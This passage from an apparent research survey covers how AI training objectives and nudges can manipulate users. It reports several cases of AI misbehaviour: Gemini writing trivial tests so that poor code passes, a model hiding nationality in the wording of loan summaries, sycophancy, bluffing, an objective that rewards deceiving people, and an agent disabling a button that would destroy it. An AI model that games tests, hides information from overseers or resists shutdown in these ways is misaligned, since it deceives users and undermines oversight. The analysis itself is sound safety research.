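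Suppose the agent loses a point for each hour by which Ruth falls short of the eight she wants. She gets six, so the agent starts at −2. If it persuades her that six hours are plenty, an ordinary score rises to 0. The path-specific score stays at −2, because it is calculated as if she still wanted eight. If the agent dims the lights and she sleeps seven hours, both scores rise to −1. If she also comes to love mornings, that change doesn't affect the agent's score.

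Designers need some estimate of the default course, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to get one:

- With a *policy baseline*, they choose a policy they trust and simulate how Z would develop under it. This is the most principled method, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- With a *state baseline*, they use a rule for how Z tends to change by itself, such as how people's views on sleep usually shift with age.
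- With a *fixed state*, they assume that Z stays as it is now. This is reasonable if they can record Z and expect little change.

Whichever method they use, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored, or the chain returns.

Unlike the effects reading, the path-specific objective uses its baseline only for scoring, so Ruth's agent may dim the lights even if this makes her more likely to become a morning person. The same tolerance can also allow harmful changes. If Z covers a person's whole cognitive state and the default is to do nothing, the objective is close to the natural shifts reward in the last section's table. An agent trained on it would leave Bob alone, but it could still turn Derek into a miserable poet.

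### The person on the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first test the objective in a very small environment, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1, because most of the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it and blocking the way. The person's position is the delicate state. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself.

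An ordinary agent pushes the person aside, takes the short path and collects 10. For the path-specific agent, the value of each path is calculated as if the person stayed on the short path whatever the agent did. The short path is therefore worth nothing to it, even after a push, so it takes the long path and collects 1.

| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average if each push cost 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
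| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path, unless an accidental push opens the short one | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In this world a penalty for pushing would work just as well, as the last column shows. That penalty is easy to write because everyone agrees that pushing people into rivers is wrong. The method is meant for cases like political opinion, where nobody knows what penalty to write.

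The last row shows what happens after an accident. The agent recalculates at every step from the current state of the world. Once the person is in the river, the default course also has them in the river, and the short path is worth 10. The objective leaves out only the changes in Z that the agent's next actions would cause, so the agent still responds to changes that have already happened.

If the person simply slipped, this seems acceptable as far as the ice cream goes, since taking the long way round would not help them. But the agent also has no reason to pull them out, because their position is delicate and the agent earns nothing by moving them into the river or out of it. An agent trained this way is safe around people only if someone else is looking after them.

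Accidents that the agent itself causes are more troubling. The clumsy agent averages a reward of 1.43 and the careful one 1. Neither has any reason to push on purpose, but a developer who chose between them by reward would keep the clumsy one.

The same responsiveness matters for people who are already vulnerable, such as the simulated users whom Williams and Carroll's models learned to identify. If designers treated gullibility as delicate, an agent would gain nothing by making a user more gullible, but it could still gain by exploiting a user who was already gullible. To prevent that, designers would also have to treat as delicate whatever the agent changes in exploiting the user, such as the user's opinion of its advice.

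### A simulated feed

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that short-sighted training does not reliably remove the incentive to change users. The paper distinguishes an absent incentive from a hidden one, which exists but which the learner does not act on. A change in the training method can cause the learner to start acting on a hidden incentive, even if the measure of success stays the same.

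In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and under plain training it almost never did. When they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, agents often cooperated. Each learner was still training on its immediate reward, but selection favoured those that had given up reward now for more later.

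One remedy, called context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits the effects of its actions. In small tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with plain training, although with ten learners and very frequent selection, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news feed.

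Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used the same feed to test their method. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users click according to their interests, and those who get good recommendations come back more often. The test also assumes that users become more interested in whatever the feed shows them. Every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. They then selected recommenders by how well each would have done if users' interests had followed their default course.

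Over 100 runs with different random seeds, this slowed the drift in users' interests without any meaningful loss of accuracy. All three ways of estimating the default course gave similar results, with the policy baseline slightly ahead, and each added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. Context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and increased drift.

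Yet interests drifted even when the recommendations were random. The simulated users grow fonder of anything they see, so any feed changes them, and an accurate feed changes them faster because it shows them the same topics more often. In the paper's terms, their interests are not stable. This growing fondness is an assumption of the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly real feeds change people. It does show that a recommender with no incentive to change its users can still change them.

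### Not aiming at a change and not causing it

Krueger and colleagues see some merit in this gap. They often prefer an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, because the first lets preferences change in response to good arguments or evidence. An agent rewarded for keeping Ruth's opinions constant might hide a convincing article from her.

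An agent with no incentive to change people may still change them, depending on the options it has. A comment on *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, a 2021 post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, describes a site that suggests five posts in a row and loses any visitor who declines one. Visitors have a 50% chance of accepting each post about cats. They have only a 40% chance of accepting a first post about pandas, but anyone who reads it becomes fascinated and accepts every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore bring two clicks on average, and five cat posts bring about one. But an agent that calculates as if the visitor's interests stayed fixed gives every panda post a 40% chance, so it shows cats. If every available post changes people's opinions, though, the agent will change them whichever post it chooses.

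The content that best serves a person by their current standards is sometimes also content that changes them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt imagine a user who is most interested in material that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone could pick that material purely for its interest, and the outcome would be the same as if radicalising the user had been its aim.

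Armstrong and Gorman themselves raise a more technical problem. In their example, an algorithm chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game. The game has two equally good weapons, a longsword and a spectacular mace, but the mace costs more. A player who loses to someone with the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To stop this manipulation, the designers have the algorithm predict purchases as though the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

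But losing to the mace also teaches the player how a mace is used. The algorithm therefore has to predict what a player would buy after learning about maces without coming to overrate them, and its data may contain no such player. Two explanations would then fit the data equally well, one in which purchases depend on the player's ranking and one in which they depend on the player's knowledge of maces. The correction works if the algorithm adopts the first. Under the second, it will predict that the player will buy the mace and will keep pushing it, because the knowledge is acting as a proxy for the ranking and nobody marked it as delicate.

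In the comments on the post, one of the control-incentive researchers agreed that an agent without a control incentive may still influence something as a side effect. The team therefore adopted the narrower term "instrumental control incentive" in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable.

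Kanwal and Tran would measure the change in people and limit it, whatever its cause. One of their proposed constraints measures how far a person's different layers of preference support conflicting actions, adds this up over the whole interaction, and rules out any policy that takes the total above a set tolerance. Unlike the path-specific objective, such a limit could catch the drift in the simulated feed. But someone would have to decide how to measure inner conflict and how much of it to allow, and delicate state was designed to avoid that sort of judgment. Kanwal and Tran present the constraint as part of a theoretical sketch.

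### What designers still have to know

Designers who use the path-specific objective must also make a moral judgment about what belongs in Z. The agent can manipulate whatever they leave out, but it may be unable to help if they include too much.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows both possibilities in two toy games. In the first, a defender who is occasionally weak can bluff an attacker by standing firm. The defender stopped bluffing when the attacker's response was removed from its training objective. In the second, one player knows a number and earns points when the other guesses it, but occasionally would earn more from a wrong guess. With the other player's response removed from its objective, the informed player could earn nothing and learned nothing, not even to report the number honestly. Option (d), reporting the evidence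 on sleep, has the same problem if Ruth's beliefs are in Z.

Sahbane and colleagues got better results from a monitor that rejected deceptive policies during training and allowed honest ones. In the second game, training with this monitor produced the best honest policy. But the monitor had to check every possible situation, which might be unworkable outside a toy game, and training had to start from a policy already known to be safe.

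The path-specific score is also hard to measure. Suppose Ruth's agent moves a late meeting. The new calendar affects her sleep directly, and over time it may also affect her opinions. Computing the score requires knowing how she would sleep with the new calendar and the opinions she would have developed under the old one. No experiment can give her both histories at once. Beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot identify the score, however many people take part. A simulator can combine the two histories, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator. Designers also need some way to observe Z, which is hard when it consists of beliefs.

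### Versions for language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models by cutting the planning horizon to a single step. The agent's reward for each step consists only of the immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will turn out to be. The paper proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the current state and rewards, but not over later states or rewards.

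In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. In another experiment, the model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on them using only its summaries. It learned to encode nationality in the wording of the summaries with ordinary training, but not with MONA.

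These experiments test whether a model sets up its own later rewards, but they do not include a user whose wants or beliefs can change. The closest equivalent in MONA is the overseer. MONA only partly protects the overseer, because the model still gains by making the overseer think well of its current step. MONA also cannot eliminate sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because a single flattering reply can earn its reward immediately.

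*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) addresses that problem by correcting the reward. It shows that training on human feedback increases sycophancy when the learned reward is higher, on average, for answers that endorse the user's belief, and it derives the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents the increase. This is possible because agreement with a stated belief is easy to define, unlike a drift in someone's values.

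Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, deal with false expectations. A shopping assistant that collects ratings straight after a conversation can raise them by exaggerating what a television will do. Their method first simulates what happens after the purchase and only then collects the rating, so inflating the shopper's hopes no longer pays. They compared the two kinds of training in a study with 200 people:

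| | Rated straight after the chat | Rated after simulated outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the purchase met the shopper's needs (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Shoppers were about equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that training can remove the reward for misleading people about a product. But the underlying model treats the shopper's preferences as fixed, so an assistant that made people want the worse television might still get high ratings after they found out what they had bought.

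Farquhar and colleagues are also wary of feedback based on outcomes. When they based the overseer's forecast on what a frozen copy of the model went on to do, the model being trained learned to convey nationality to that copy through the tone of its summaries. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer in advance. Liang and colleagues in effect reply that an assistant can distort people's predictions, so each method prevents a kind of exploitation that the other allows.

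*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) also uses a counterfactual default, but to protect a language model's answers from pressure by the user. The method holds the model to the answer it would have given without the pressure, while still letting genuine evidence change that answer. With a version that protected the user, Ruth's agent could earn credit for informing her but not for wearing her down. To build one, designers would need a way to tell evidence from pressure when the agent supplies both.

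## Rules that need no model of what people want: widening options and respecting boundaries

The training methods in the last section leave designers to decide which of a person's beliefs and wants an agent should have no reason to change, and which influences on them count as evidence. Both decisions are hard, and two other proposals try to avoid them. One has the AI increase what a person can bring about, whatever she wants. The other has it respect a boundary around her, which designers locate by tracing the flow of information.

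### Counting reachable states

Engineers call the largest amount of information that a channel can carry its capacity. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the world as a channel, with an agent's actions as the input and the state of the world some steps later as the output. They called the capacity of this channel *empowerment*:

empowerment in state s = max I(A₁, …, A_T ; S_T | s)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the actions A₁ to A_T provide about the following state S_T. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the actions.

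If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the person can reach. Suppose a man in a wheelchair can get to any of four places in a room before time runs out. His empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot opens a door to a second room, putting four more places within reach, his empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The robot can increase the man's empowerment this way without finding out where he wants to go. A second door into the same room would add nothing, because it leads to no new places, and a door that jams at random would add less than a full bit.

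Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), used this measure to train assistants by adding the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward. In their first test, heavy blocks hem in a simulated person, and the assistant can move the blocks but does not know the person's goal. They compared the empowerment assistant with one that guesses the goal from the person's movements. When the person started in the centre of the grid and the guesser had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, both assistants always succeeded, the guesser in 2.57 steps on average and the empowerment assistant in 4.8. When neither candidate was correct, the guesser's success rate fell to 55%. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the guesser no further clues.

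Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot that could not see the landing site. Participants landed 33% of the time with a copilot trained partly on a rough stand-in for empowerment, and 17% with one trained without it. Judging by participants' comments, the empowerment copilot gave them less control over the side thrusters but kept the craft slower and steadier, which helped most of them guide it to the site. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go to many places and landing uses up those options. The measure doesn't account for the fact that people often want options so that they can eventually take one.

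### Stopping at the decision

Calculating empowerment directly takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced the explicit calculation with a learned estimate, and Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, extended the idea to language models that help people write code. Their method picks a point in each of a set of existing programs and trains the assistant to write the longest continuation that a language model can readily predict, then stop. Predictable code gives the programmer little influence over what the program becomes, so the assistant writes that part and leaves the important decisions to the programmer.

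In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions the researchers capped at 20 tokens (word fragments). The programmers accepted 8.08% of the assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other model's. The assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because in tests with a simulated programmer the method also led to more correct programs than a model capped at ten tokens.

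The method measures empowerment only loosely, using the predictability of one continuation as a rough upper bound on it. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops when they have a decision to make, at least on competitive programming problems, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a general objective. The measure also has to be applied to the person, not the assistant. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it to gauge how capable an AI agent is, and an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would be seeking power for itself.

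### Options that nobody wants

Being able to reach more states can be worthless to a person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible histories and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits of empowerment. Another assistant blocks every goal but provides a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 histories and 9 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would provide the switches.

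Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore count attainable goals instead of reachable states. Their measure of one person's power is

power = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining goal g if she pursued it)^ζ

where the sum covers every goal she might have, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With ζ = 2, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. In a small simulated world, a robot trained on this measure fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs, without knowing which square the person was trying to reach.

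The measure also accounts for people's mistakes, so adding options doesn't always increase it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person with more options is less likely to pick the one she intended, and β describes how well she chooses. When ζ = 2, her power is highest with e^β − 1 options, or about six for β = 2. Going from six options to twenty lowers her chance of picking the right one from about 60% to 28%, and her power from 1.1 bits to 0.65. The channel capacity, which doesn't account for her mistakes, rises from 2.6 to 4.3 bits.

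Temptation is a harder test than confusion. Suppose that at eleven Ruth might want either to sleep or to watch another episode, and that her phone makes sleep harder to achieve even when she wants it. With some invented numbers and ζ = 2, the measure gives:

| Ruth's phone at eleven | Chance of an episode, if she pursues that | Chance of sleep, if she pursues that | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
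| No lock | 1 | 0.3 | 0.12 bits |
| A lock she can open with a tap | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.38 bits |
| A lock she cannot open | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

The measure favours the easily opened lock, which seems sensible. But it would still rank the unbreakable lock last if Ruth had begged for one at noon, because it counts the episode as a goal like any other. Being able to order an unbreakable lock increases her power at noon, but having one reduces her power at eleven. The 2025 objective gives extra weight to moments when people have little power, so it tends to favour refusing her.

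All of this still depends on some assumptions about what people want, because someone has to decide which goals go into the sum. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) suggests drawing them from what language models have learned about human goals in general. The assistant then doesn't have to guess what Ruth wants tonight, but it still needs a picture of what people tend to want, because without one it would go back to handing out switches.

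### Raising the score by changing the person

An AI can also increase a person's power by making her better at choosing. In the menu example, training that raised β from 2 to 3 would increase Ruth's power from 1.1 to 1.9 bits with the same six options. Adding more options could not achieve this, since six is already about the best number for her. Heitzig and Potham want the AI to improve human cognition in this way, and expect it to teach people useful skills, which psychologists would call a boost. An objective that sounds like pure environment-shaping therefore favors person-shaping whenever that is the easier way to raise the score.

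The objective can also reward deception. Suppose everyone on Ruth's team answers email at midnight because each expects the others to. An AI might free them all from this by falsely telling each one that the others had stopped. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their objective may reward an AI for giving people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them less able to get what they want. They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI predicts, but say it is unclear whether this incentive to deceive is undesirable. Someone who thinks people have a claim not to be deceived, however much they gain by it, has to add a separate rule against deception.

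The objective may also lead the AI to remove people's option to destroy it. In another toy model, the AI usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because losing its help for good would reduce people's power. These predictions come from very simple models and informal reasoning, so they show what the objective gives an AI an incentive to do, not how a real system would behave.

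In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prove a more general link between controlling one's surroundings and responding to them. They define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, and show that this equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob's play is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice. If Ruth's AI agent controlled everything she saw, its power over her would equal her responsiveness to it.

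They also show that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period cannot exceed a fixed limit. In their example, a mouse moves along a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. At the other, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing. If an AI gave someone complete control over everything she observed, she would learn nothing new from her surroundings. Below the limit, though, both quantities can rise together, so more control over her surroundings need not mean less influence from them. The measure is also based only on behaviour, so it cannot distinguish Ruth taking an umbrella because of the forecast from Ruth coming to want different things.

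### Other people in the room

Ruth's surroundings include her colleagues, so her agent can affect them even when it changes only her calendar. If it moves a late meeting to eight in the morning, one of them may have to find a babysitter. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few available meeting rooms, which makes the manager's day easier to arrange and everyone else's harder.

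They tested the problem in small simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained the assistant only to help the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Each row of the table gives the percentage of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
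| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that served an inferred goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated those movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, because it already modeled the bystander as moving at random. But it obstructed the bystander in other ways, such as by staying on the bystander's goal.

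These figures depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moves the box because the user has no use for that corner. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by luck, so the bystander counts as losing power, even though they would have been just as trapped with no assistant at all. The experiment still shows that an assistant trained for one person can make things worse for another without aiming to.

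As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

Heitzig and Potham go further by protecting whoever has the least power. The simplest version of their objective is to minimize the sum of 2^(−power) over all people. If Ruth and a colleague each have 1 bit of power, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the agent takes away the colleague's last choice, his term alone becomes 1, so no gain in Ruth's power can bring the sum back down to 1. This would protect the colleague well, but the agent would no longer be working mainly for Ruth, and she might not pay for it.

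Roboticists use the term "environment shaping" for another response to side effects, in which a person changes the environment to suit the robot. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), Saisubramanian and Zilberstein have people make small changes, such as covering a rug before the robot pushes a box across it, so that the robot can do its task with less damage.

### A boundary made of information

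The second proposal limits how an AI may reach a person. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tries to define the boundary of a living system, such as a cell, a person or a country, without mentioning what it likes. He divides the state of the world into four parts:

- the *viscera* (V), or inside of the system;
- the *active boundary* (A), which the inside mainly controls, such as Ruth's voice and hands;
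- the *passive boundary* (P), which the outside mainly controls, such as her eyes and ears;
- the *environment* (E), which is everything else.

In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest: once we know the blanket, the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. Critch calls his version a *directed* Markov blanket because influence should enter through P and leave through A. Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leak. *Infiltration* is

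I(next V, next A ; E | V, A, P)

averaged or otherwise combined over time. Suppose we already know the complete present state of Ruth's inside and her boundary. Infiltration is how much more the state of the outside would tell us about her inside and her actions a moment later. If it is zero, the outside affects her only through her senses.

The system must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going. Critch describes these decisions with a rule that takes V, A and P as inputs. The rule can describe the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration, because infiltration means that something outside affects the system without passing through P.

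The definition is attractive for AI safety because causation and mutual information mean the same thing to everyone, however much people's preferences differ. Critch speculates that this is why respect for boundaries emerges as a norm among very different living things. The means reading of the principle that AI should shape environments needs a way to say what counts as "outside the person", and the definition offers one.

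### Surgery, tumours and talk

Surgery involves a great deal of infiltration, because the scalpel bypasses the senses and acts directly inside the body. Critch allows for welcome boundary crossings, such as two single-celled organisms opening their membranes to exchange DNA, as long as each opens up in accordance with its own decision rule. A patient who agrees to an operation meets this condition. An unconscious patient after a car crash has made no decision, and she might die if the surgeon waited for one.

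Cancer raises the opposite problem, because the tumour is already inside the body. An AI whose only rule was to avoid infiltration could let the tumour grow without breaking that rule. Critch also hopes that AI will help living systems to continue, and on that ground it should help remove the tumour. Preserving a living system can therefore require crossing a boundary that the AI is also meant to respect.

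Speech is the most serious case for the design principle. Everything Ruth's agent says to her enters through her ears, which are part of the passive boundary, so infiltration is zero whether the agent tells her the truth or persuades her that she needs less sleep. The definition settles how the means reading treats speech, but only by permitting both honest information and manipulation.

Designers would need a standard for good reasoning to separate manipulation from good argument, and information flow does not supply one. A defender might define manipulation as whatever stops Ruth from following her existing decision rule. That would catch an agent that wore her down until she could no longer make decisions. But it would also catch a good argument that changed her rule, and it would miss flattery if her rule is to believe anyone who flatters her.

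### Where the boundary lies

Drawing the boundary is also difficult. In the comments on Critch's post, the researcher Scott Garrabrant praises the idea but doubts that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since some features seem to be under the control of both sides or neither. Critch replies that one could use a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors to calculate how much each side controls each feature, then assign the feature accordingly. Another commenter asks when a fetus acquires a boundary and how a dying person loses one. A graded measure can describe such gradual changes, but people would still have to decide how much protection each degree deserves.

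Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), which criticises the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of living systems. Friston's theory uses a division nearly identical to Critch's. They point out that a Markov blanket is a property of a model, and that its location depends on which variables the modeller includes. The mathematics therefore cannot identify the one true boundary between an organism and the world without further assumptions, which need their own defence. In his reply, *The Empire Strikes Back* (2022), Maxwell Ramstead disputes their distinction between blankets as statistical tools and blankets as real boundaries.

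A designer could accept the objection and still use the measure, by choosing a boundary for practical or legal reasons and then checking for leaks. But many of the verdicts would depend on that choice. Ruth's phone holds her reminders, her contacts and much else she would otherwise have to remember, and some philosophers would count it as part of her mind. If the phone is outside her boundary, an agent may delete her bedtime reminder as freely as it dims a lamp, but if it is inside, even the eleven o'clock lock crosses the boundary and needs her consent.

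## Defaults, layouts and other arrangements of choices

Ruth's phone locks at eleven unless she says otherwise. The lock is a default, the outcome a person gets by doing nothing. Defaults are one part of choice architecture, the way someone arranges and presents options. Other parts include the order of dishes in a canteen, the wording of a letter and the timing of a reminder.

### How a default works

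Suppose Ruth starts a job where the employer pays 5% of her salary into a pension unless she opts out. A friend at another firm gets the same pension only if he asks for it. Both have the same options and can switch by email, but Ruth is much more likely to end up saving. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of this kind. Where the outcome was a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by 27 percentage points on average.

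Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three channels through which defaults work, called ease, endorsement and endowment, and found that defaults had larger effects when they worked through endorsement or endowment. Suppose Ruth sees a pension form with a box already ticked. Leaving it ticked is easier, because to untick it she has to send the email and, more tiringly, first work out how much she would rather save. She may also take the tick as advice, assuming that the personnel department knows what suits most people. The experiments in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* found that people do read defaults this way, for both organ donation and retirement saving. Finally, once she has the pension, opting out feels like giving something up.

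Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tried to separate the explanations in an experiment with 949 employees in Afghanistan. An open lottery decided whether each employee would start by saving 5% of salary or nothing, so nobody had reason to take the default as advice. Starting at 5% still raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% match on savings. Employees could change the rate with a phone call or a text message, but reminders persuaded hardly anyone to do it. A financial consultation did get people to switch, especially the part that calculated how much they would save at different rates. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people kept the default mainly because thinking through the alternatives was hard and easy to put off.

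### What the default changes

The employer has changed only a form, so a default satisfies the means reading of the principle. But unlike a wheelchair ramp, which works whatever its user thinks, a ticked box affects Ruth's savings only if she tends to put off paperwork, trust advice or dislike losses. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) treats a nudge as a feature of the environment that triggers a disposition in the person.

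The three channels also differ in how much they change the person. Ease can leave Ruth's beliefs and wants unchanged, because it only makes one option more trouble than the other. Endorsement works by changing what she believes about the pension. Endowment makes her want to keep something she might never have asked for. The same ticked box can therefore be environment-shaping for one employee and person-shaping for another, and the employer usually can't tell which it is.

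Some of the change can outlast the default. After six months, Blumenstock and colleagues stopped all the financial incentives and asked every employee to decide whether to go on saving. Overall 45% chose to, including roughly 50% of those who had started at 5% and 40% of the others. The 5% group also reported feeling more financially secure, and two years later they still had larger savings balances. The payroll default had changed the employees as well as their accounts, perhaps by forming a habit of saving or by teaching them something about its costs and benefits.

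### How much nudges do

Researchers usually compare nudges using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the nudged and un-nudged groups divided by the typical spread within a group. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 400 results from over 200 studies and found an average of 0.43 (corrected from 0.45 in an early version), which is by convention a small to medium effect.

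However, researchers and journals tend not to publish trials that find no effect, so published studies are not a fair sample of all studies. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several statistical models of this bias, and found that the average effect almost disappeared.

| Kind of nudge | Example | Average *d* before correction | After correction | After correction, using only each study's most precise result |
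| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | A letter comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | A default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | A reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, fared best, but after correction for publication bias their effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.43. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this bias in studies of defaults alone, though they caution that their test is unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

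Other critics object to the averages themselves. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked up the studies with the most extreme results in two of the categories. One study randomly assigned 46 teenagers to get either twice-daily texts about when to dim the lights and get into bed, or no reminders, and found no overall effect on how long they slept. Among the 20 non-Hispanic white participants, those who got the texts did sleep longer, and the meta-analysis included only this result (*d* = 1.18), its largest effect for a reminder. The largest effect for food (*d* = 3.08) came from a study in which people ate more pasta when a canteen served bigger portions of it. One of that study's authors says it involved no nudging.

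Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a different problem with the near-zero average. The correction assumes that the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, this implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. That may be true, but the data would look the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. A method that doesn't assume a bell curve, applied only to the positive results, gives a mean of 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60). This suggests that many of the reported successes are real. However, the mean doesn't predict how well a new nudge would work, because it excludes negative results.

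Both sides accept that the effects of nudges vary greatly. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) makes an exception for a few techniques, such as defaults.

DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the missing-studies problem by obtaining the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. They compared these with trials from academic journals:

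| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Typical (median) size of a nudged group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share doing the desired thing without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

A trial with groups of a few hundred people can reliably detect only a large effect, so the small trials that were published tended to be those with large estimates. In the later published version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to this selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the academic trials involved more in-person contact, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. An extra 1.4 points may still be worth having when the letter was going out anyway. DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes of default from the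 comparison, so it is better evidence about the reminders Ruth's agent might send than about the lock.

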